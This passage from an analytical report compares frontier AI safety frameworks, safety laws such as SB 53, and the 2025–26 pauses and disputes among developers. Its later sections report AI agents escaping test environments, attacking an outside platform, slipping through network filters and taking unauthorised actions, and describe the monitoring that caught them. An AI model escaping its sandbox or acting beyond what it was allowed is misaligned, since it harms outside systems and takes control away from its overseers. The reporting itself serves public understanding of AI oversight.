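The department's main argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, Congress decides what the military may do, and a company's executives should not add prohibitions of their own. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. As a practical example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under attack might not have time to make that call.

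The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, made a narrower case after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argued that a vendor creates uncertainty for the military if it supplies an essential system while keeping control over some lawful uses.

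Anthropic agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. It said it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In his view, Anthropic was declining to sell Claude for two purposes, one of which the model could not yet perform safely. He replied that "lawful" was too weak a standard for surveillance because legislators had not written the law with AI in mind.

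Anthropic's argument is stronger on weapons than on surveillance. Anthropic knows better than the department how Claude fails, but it has no special authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept. Congress should decide that, although a company doesn't have to help with the surveillance in the meantime.

The department's argument is stronger when it has fewer suppliers. If only one company can do the work, its usage policy may determine what the military is able to do. The decision stays with the government when it can buy from another company instead. According to Mowshowitz, Claude was the only model running on classified networks when the dispute broke out, so the department had some reason to worry. Michael has since called this reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now buys from several developers.

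### Competition and coercion

A developer can keep a limit that a large customer dislikes if its model is good enough to make up for it. Suppose Claude with its limits is worth $100 million a year to the department, and the best unrestricted rival, at the same price, is worth $90 million. The department would stay with Claude, but it would leave if the rival improved enough to be worth $101 million. Michael told reporters in September that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, though he had good reason to praise the replacements.

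The department's move shows that a large buyer can find rivals willing to accept looser terms. It is weaker evidence that competition made those rivals loosen their terms, since OpenAI had deleted its ban on military uses two years earlier. The published contracts don't show whether Google or xAI gave up any limits to win Anthropic's share of the work. Anthropic made the clearest concessions, agreeing to drop most of its restrictions before the talks failed. It did so while the department had other suppliers to turn to, as we would expect in a race to the bottom.

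The government also ordered other customers to leave, which an ordinary customer can't do. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the bans, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that saw this might accept the department's terms out of fear, even if it had no competitors, so the agreements of May 2026 are poor evidence of what competition alone would do.

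Consumers reacted differently. Axios reported that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after Anthropic refused. This is some evidence for a race to the top, but the dispute also gave Anthropic a lot of free publicity, and people who download an app don't necessarily pay for it. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it would need many new subscribers to replace the business it stood to lose.

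Some employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic, filing a brief in the appeals court in a personal capacity. Both companies still signed agreements for "lawful operational use" less than two months later. The terms that the department announced show no sign that consumers or staff made either company more careful.

Anthropic survived the refusal and raised a record sum when it went public in November. But Judge Lin had suspended the penalties within a month, and she attributed the company's continued federal contracts and higher valuation to that suspension. A smaller developer that depended on military work, or that could not afford two lawsuits, would have had much more reason to accept the department's terms.

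## What the published safety frameworks have in common

A frontier safety framework restricts the developer itself, unlike a usage policy, which restricts the developer's customers. The published frameworks have much the same headings, but the commitments under each heading vary a great deal.

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time and found nine recurring elements. The comparison included frameworks from Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, an Emirati technology group; and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models.

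| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
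| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Plans for updating the framework | 12 | None |

All twelve companies plan for changes to their framework, but only eight give conditions for halting development. METR counts an element even if the company barely commits to it, so the eight include NVIDIA, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft, another of the eight, promises to pause development and release if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

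Some of the frameworks' wording is so close that one company probably copied another or both used the same draft. Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Magic's equivalent is "a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling".

### Where the promises become optional

A threshold is a level of ability at which a developer should strengthen its protections. Anthropic set its threshold for biological weapons at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background obtain and use one. Amazon set its threshold at the ability to let a non-expert do so reliably, by giving more help than an internet search provides. Honest testers could disagree about whether a model's help was "significant" under Anthropic's threshold.

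xAI gives numbers instead. Before release, its model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test that pressures models to lie. The second limit is easy to check, but a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass. xAI also describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize".

Seven companies promise to draw out a model's full abilities in tests, for example by giving it tools or training it not to refuse, because an attacker could do the same. Testing schedules vary more. Naver aims to test every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has "meaningful new capabilities", which leaves the timing to Google's judgment. OpenAI promises independent evaluation only for launches it thinks warrant deeper testing, and only "when available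 and feasible".

Eleven companies promise to protect their models' weights because a thief could remove the safeguards. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", so it could cite cost as a reason to do less. Google recommends a security level for each threshold but can accept a lower level if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

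Every framework covers safeguards on released models, though Magic names only two examples of what it "might employ". Amazon writes that it "will not deploy" a model that crosses a threshold until it has added adequate safeguards, while OpenAI's leaders may accept whatever risk remains and release the model. Some developers also allow themselves to relax a safeguard if a rival does not use it.

Accountability can mean little more than naming the person who decides. Cohere, for example, gives its chief scientist the final say on releases. Anthropic promised that an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures worked.

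### Scoring the promises

Counting headings does not distinguish firm promises from vague ones. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, assessed the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

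A company scored 0 per cent if it ignored a criterion, 10 if it barely acknowledged it, 25 for a partial answer, 50 for a moderate one with important gaps, and 75, 90 or 100 for stronger answers. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them (including deciding how much risk is acceptable), treating them with safeguards, and governing the company's decisions. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores.

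| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
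| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best commitment on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Many of the frameworks share the same gaps. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards on released models, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk. The best score for firm commitments to halt development if safeguards fall short was 50 per cent.

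Cohere's last place fits the earlier evidence about business customers. Its framework covers malware, insecure code, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, most of which could embarrass or harm a company that buys Cohere's models. Cohere leaves out nuclear weapons, radiological weapons and models that copy themselves, on the grounds that research into those dangers is immature. Because it sells to businesses, it may lose few sales by leaving them out.

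### Why companies haven't copied the best practices

The 54 per cent in the table's last row is the score a company would get by adopting, for each criterion, the strongest commitment that any of the twelve had already made. Suppose one firm scores 80 on audits and 20 on testing, and another scores 20 on audits and 80 on testing. Each averages 50, but a firm that matched the higher score in each area would average 80. The 54 per cent is three times the median and 20 points above Anthropic's score, the highest of the twelve, so even Anthropic could improve substantially by adopting commitments that other companies have already made.

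OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and Stelling and colleagues scored them one point apart overall, but neither has simply copied the other. OpenAI has a standing group that advises its leaders on safety and scored 90 per cent on that criterion, while Anthropic scored 10. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its framework and scored 75 per cent for that, while OpenAI scored zero. Either company could adopt the other's arrangement without any new science.

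If competition were strongly raising safety commitments, we would expect the gap between the median company and the best practices to close quickly. The gap is widest in governance, where a company that combined the best practices would score 75 per cent and the median company scores 20. Stelling and colleagues point out that banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies have models to follow. This gap therefore looks more like a lack of will or pressure than of knowledge. In risk analysis, where the figures are 39 and 17 per cent, good methods may not exist yet.

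The scores don't fit minimal convergence either. They range from 8 to 34 per cent, so the strongest framework scores about four times as high as the weakest. The companies have converged on a format but still promise different levels of protection.

There is a more charitable explanation for some of the gap. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside what Stelling and colleagues call the frontier five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). A company whose models are far from dangerous can easily promise an elaborate response to danger, because it may never have to keep the promise. A leading developer that declined to make the same promise might just be more realistic about keeping it.

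The 54 per cent may also be somewhat too high because it uses the best score on each criterion, which may be a scoring error. If all twelve companies deserved 25 per cent on a criterion, but the scorers were unsure about one and gave it 50, the best practice would count as 50. Such errors add up over 65 criteria, because harsh errors rarely lower the maximum and so rarely cancel them out. The checks for consistency between companies should have reduced the problem, and it seems unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

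### What the scores can't measure

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company with good practices would score badly if its framework lacked detail. A company can also score well for promises it doesn't keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them. Companies also get credit for having a threshold, even if it is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it.

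The study's criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Stelling and colleagues describe the standard they set as aspirational. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent, measured against the practices of the nuclear power industry, doesn't mean that it does a third of what is needed. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether they favoured G42.

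Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind here. It made more explicit commitments on some points, while Google relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Neither ranking is enough to determine which company is safer.

### Promises that grew weaker

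Both comparisons are out of date because they used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and the current version in METR's index is 3.4. Among other changes since then, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally and published a long explanation.

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were conducting their study, and both weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why. xAI's February 2025 draft promised outside tests of its safeguards, but the August version said only that xAI "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency became "we may notify". xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had already exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks, so keeping them would have been awkward for xAI.

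Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. Version 2.0 of its framework set a threshold at AI that substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 dropped the example and the dates, and refers only to "historical rates". Google had promised that it "will" update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, but now says it "may" do so if necessary. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". The revision weakened these commitments but broadened the framework, which now covers all four of the main kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for. No other company's framework covers all four.

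For its AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

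Anthropic ranked first in the index with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral received failing grades. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but a company's rank can change even if its promises stay the same. The earlier edition that Stelling and colleagues cite had only 33 indicators, so some of the movement may come from changes to the index.

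Critics object mainly to the choice of reviewers. Axios notes that several are prominent researchers and advocates who share the institute's fears. Mistral objects that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own controls. Missing information may also have lowered some grades, because the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that all three companies that failed had left unanswered. These criticisms apply more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new frameworks.

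The Foundation Model Transparency Index separately scores how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford and other universities gave companies an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. But they changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, in 2025, so the fall doesn't mean that a typical developer became that much more secretive. A company can also earn points by openly describing poor safeguards.

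### When the law requires a framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. They must describe, among other things, how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what a court would count as a violation.

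New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets them by signing the Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office its safety framework. Companies that choose not to sign must still meet the duties.

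The Code requires more than SB 53 does. Signatories must use measurable risk levels and may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it reviews its safeguards before release, but a developer could do that without promising to stop if the safeguards are inadequate. METR lists clauses in the Code, but none in SB 53, that match the two least common elements of the twelve frameworks: halting development and drawing out a model's full abilities.

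Developers helped determine how much California would require. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state's lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Accepting the EU Code would have encouraged developers to adopt the same fairly demanding text. A federal agreement could have been much easier to meet, depending on what the agency agreed to.

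### A legal minimum or a reason to promise less

A law of this kind should improve the weakest frameworks. Naver's, for example, had nothing on protecting model weights, a subject that SB 53 requires the developers it covers to address. But SB 53 mostly specifies which subjects a framework must cover and lets the developer decide how strict to be.

That gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Suppose one developer promises to test for biological risks every three months, another promises to test "as appropriate", and each runs only one test in a year. The first has missed three tests and could face fines of up to $3 million if a court counted each missed test as a violation. The second, though just as careless, has probably broken no promise.

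Anthropic's response to the new laws fits this concern. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Keeping two documents lets a company promise more in one than it is willing to put in the other, where it could be fined for breaking its promises. This may also protect the stronger promises, since Anthropic would have more reason to cut them if it could be fined for breaking them.

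The weaker wording at xAI and Google is less clear evidence. Both companies changed it in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, though the EU's duties were already approaching or in force. Competition would also give them a reason to avoid firm commitments, and Grok 4's test results gave xAI a more immediate motive. Someone could separate these causes by comparing later revisions by developers the laws cover with those by developers they don't. If only the covered developers replaced "will" with "may", the law would be the more likely cause.

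An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the framework, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity, and OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the relevant passage was ambiguous.

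If ambiguity turns out to be a good defence, other developers will have little reason to write clearly. Outside criticism could still give them one, because a company that has to explain an unclear promise in public may decide to fix it.

### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). It wanted the state to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). OpenAI was already tightening its own test environments, so it had less to lose from a law that made its rivals do the same.

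California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, partly over its public assurances about safety. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. He also alleges that it broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

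OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Even if that is true, it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its precautions misleadingly.

Bonta sued under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, so he could win without proving that OpenAI broke its published framework. The unfair competition law prohibits fraudulent business practices, so a company can be penalized for a misleading promise even if no statute required it to make one. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company, so 200 violations by both would total $1 million, the amount a single breach of a framework can cost under SB 53. Bonta also wants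 OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could be far more.

The two claims give developers different incentives. If Bonta wins the claim about misleading assurances, other companies' lawyers may advise them to say less about safety. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so a developer could face it even if it had promised nothing.

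## Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

A developer that promises a burdensome safeguard may fall behind a rival that does without it. Some developers limit this risk with an adjustment clause, which lets them relax a safeguard if a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without it. But the clause also lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are.

### What OpenAI's clause permits

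OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, by which OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

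The adjustment clause, under the heading "Marginal risk", applies if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Once OpenAI has rigorously confirmed this, it may lower the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, but only if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

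OpenAI makes all of these judgments itself. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

The clause rests on a reasonable argument. If anyone can download a rival's model that explains how to carry out some attack, a filter that blocks the same explanation in ChatGPT protects almost nobody and annoys legitimate users. The argument fails if OpenAI's model is more capable or easier to use, because some attackers would then succeed only with OpenAI's help. The argument also becomes dangerous when every developer relies on it. If five developers each add 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, each can call its own contribution small, but together they add 10 points.

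### Other developers' conditions

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have also made some of their protections depend on what others do, though in quite different ways. In every case, the developer decides for itself whether the condition has been met.

| Framework | Condition | What the developer must disclose | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has confirmed High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | The change, and support for the claim that its safeguards are still stronger | Safeguards for that capability |
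| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant developers don't adopt similar protections | Nothing specific to the change | Whether Google follows the framework's protocols |
| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the harm possible | Nothing specific to the change | Whether a model crosses the threshold at all |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival has passed a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | The overall risk from AI, including its own | The safeguards it requires |
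| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | Nothing in the clause itself | Its promise to delay a model |

Google's condition is the easiest to meet because it requires only that others have failed to adopt similar protections, not that a rival has done anything dangerous. Six companies that had pledged in Seoul to publish a framework still had none in December 2025, so Google could have argued that the condition had already been met.

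Meta has no adjustment clause as such, but the test in its framework is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival's model offers the same help, Meta's model may no longer count as dangerous. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria, but it measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release in 2026 can't change that threshold. OpenAI would have to use its adjustment clause and announce it, while Meta could reach the same result through an ordinary risk assessment.

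OpenAI's framework has been in use the longest without a new version. In a separate 2026 document on its legal duties, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it was still applying the framework in September 2026. But it had begun to rethink its safety rules that August, so the 2025 clause may be changed or dropped. Google replaced its February 2025 text in September 2025. Meta has since weakened some of its commitments, according to the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index, so its 2025 terms may not match its current ones.

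### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was much firmer. In it, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever their abilities outran its capacity to carry out the matching safety procedures. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, describes this as a promise to "stop building them". The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless development threatened an imminent catastrophe, but an ordinary commercial rival would not have qualified.

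Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in October 2024, kept the duty to pause but widened the exception. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It would also have to press the US government to regulate if it lowered them. The policy therefore already made allowances for competition more than a year before the change that drew most of the criticism.

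Anthropic made that change in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. It dropped its promise to pause regardless of ordinary competition, and now says it will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as Axios quotes the policy. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits the company to publishing a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. Outsiders may learn more from the reports than they did before, but missing a roadmap goal does not by itself stop a training run.

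METR lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April, 3.3 in May and a later 3.4. These revisions apparently didn't restore the old promise, since reviewers for the July index still counted Anthropic among the companies that had weakened or dropped their commitments to pause.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a company needs outside help to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a government.

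A reader called RogerDearnaley put numbers on the main argument in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose Anthropic thinks powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, and a 60 per cent chance if anyone else does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points, assuming it had no effect on the other developers. Stopping would be the better choice if it persuaded them to take enough care to raise their chance above 80 per cent. Every developer may also believe that it is more careful than the others. They would then all continue for the same reason, although they can't all be right.

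Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation instead of turning their voluntary commitments into law. He said that all of them "succumb to the incentives", and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to stay in front, and that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

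Anthropic's condition also seems hard to meet. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a "significant lead", the promise to delay will seldom bind Anthropic. Even if a few months does count, Anthropic can still decide that it has lost its lead. Version 3.0 thus makes company policy of much the same limit found in the race models, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

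Amodei has since made a promise that is broader in one respect, because it doesn't depend on Anthropic having a lead. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. But the 2023 policy set a much lower bar, requiring a pause whenever safeguards for the next model weren't ready.

### When a conditional promise works

Whether conditional promises can hold depends on how much a firm gains by dropping a safeguard alone. Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep a safeguard. Each earns 3 if both keep it and 1 if both drop it. A firm that keeps it while its rival drops it earns 0. The table shows one firm's earnings under two assumptions about what it earns by dropping the safeguard alone.

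| The firm's choice | Rival keeps its safeguard | Rival drops its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 3 | 0 |
| Drop, if dropping alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Drop, if dropping alone pays 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a firm earns 4 by dropping the safeguard alone, it always does better by dropping it. It earns 4 instead of 3 when its rival keeps the safeguard, and 1 instead of 0 when its rival drops it. Both firms therefore drop it and earn 1 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

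If dropping alone pays 2, the firm prefers to keep its safeguard as long as its rival does. This is an assurance game, so the firm's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. Suppose the firm believes its rival will keep the safeguard with probability p. Keeping is worth 3p on average, and dropping is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The firm should therefore keep its safeguard if p is more than one half.

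A firm needs less trust in its rival if it promises to keep a safeguard only while the rival does the same. Suppose the game lasts ten months and each firm can see at the end of each month what the other has done. One firm promises to keep its safeguard until it sees its rival drop one. It thinks the rival will either follow the same rule or drop its safeguard at the start and never restore it.

If the rival follows the same rule, the firm earns 30 over the ten months. If the rival drops at once, the firm earns 0 in the first month and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 9. Had it dropped its own safeguard at the start, it would have earned 11 against a rival with the conditional rule (2, then nine months at 1) and 10 against a rival that also dropped. The conditional promise is therefore the better choice if

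30p + 9(1 − p) > 11p + 10(1 − p), which simplifies to p > 0.05.

The firm can now keep its safeguard even if it thinks there is only a 6 per cent chance that its rival will do the same, because it loses just one month's earnings if it is wrong to trust the rival. If it had promised to keep the safeguard for all ten months whatever happened, it would earn nothing against a rival that dropped its own safeguard immediately, and the chance would have to be above about 34 per cent.

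Conditional promises are less reliable when dropping a safeguard alone is worth 4. A firm then gains by dropping its safeguard in the last month, because its rival has no time left to respond. A rival that expects this will drop its own a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. The promises could still hold if there is no known last month, but a developer that expects one company to win the race decisively may think there will be a last month. This problem doesn't arise when dropping alone is worth only 2, because a firm that trusts its rival has no reason to drop its safeguard even at the end.

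A mistake can make the promise fail in either game. Suppose a firm that drops its safeguard alone gets 2, and both firms keep their safeguards for three months. Firm A then wrongly concludes that Firm B has dropped its safeguard, and drops its own in the fourth month. Firm B sees this and drops its safeguard in the fifth, which seems to confirm Firm A's suspicion. After ten months, Firm A has 17 and Firm B has 15, instead of 30 each. If each firm had a 5 per cent chance of making such a mistake each month, there would be only a 36 per cent chance that neither made one in ten months.

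OpenAI's conditions reduce this danger. Rigorous confirmation should prevent some mistakes, and a public announcement gives the rival a chance to correct one. The duty to stay above the rival can stop safeguards from falling further, but only if the rival has a similar rule. If OpenAI wrongly lowered its safeguards from 8 to 3 on some scale, a rival with the same rule could go no lower than just above 3, and OpenAI would then have to move back up. The rival would face no such minimum under Google's 2025 wording.

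In practice, developers would find it hard to avoid mistakes about their rivals, because much of the relevant activity is internal to those companies. A competitor can see whether a model is on sale, but not how closely its developer monitors it during training. Anthropic's 2024 condition was especially prone to error because it could apply when a rival was only about to cross a threshold.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

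In 2026, developers also slowed down without waiting for their rivals to do the same. OpenAI was the first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July and internal tests on 7 August suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites both events as its reasons for concern.

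According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, for two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold but continued smaller runs to test its safeguards. The pause was not purely voluntary, since OpenAI's own framework requires a halt at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

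OpenAI's new monitoring may set the company back more than the two-week pause, which takes up about 4 per cent of a year. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so the same budget pays for about 17 per cent less of that work for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had launched the model by 11 September, so the pause did not keep it off the market for long. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that high demand led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing power. A company short of computing power can use chips set aside for a delayed training run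 to serve customers, so the delay may have cost OpenAI less than it appears.

Anthropic did not match the August pause, and said at the time that it had no need to slow down. But it turned out to have paused some of its training environments after incidents of its own, to add real-time monitoring and make its test environments more secure, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. The two companies took similar steps at about the same time, but the cause seems to have been similar accidents more than imitation.

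Anthropic found those accidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. In three of them, Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. A partner had failed to isolate the test environment properly, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic warned them. Rivals that share a technology can have the same failures, which gives each its own reason to be more careful.

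OpenAI's September pause also followed an accident. On 20 September, an agent meant to search for information inside a closed environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers picked it up three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, but its public products kept working. It later gave 1 October as the end date of the pause. It abandoned the training run in which the escape occurred, losing at least some of what it had spent on it.

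OpenAI also postponed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which made it more useful but also raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI gave up immediate sales of the improved model but could still sell the earlier Astra.

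No rival announced a matching pause in direct response to OpenAI's. Amodei had already called for slower progress that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), so Anthropic was moving in the same direction. Its next delay, however, came two months later.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

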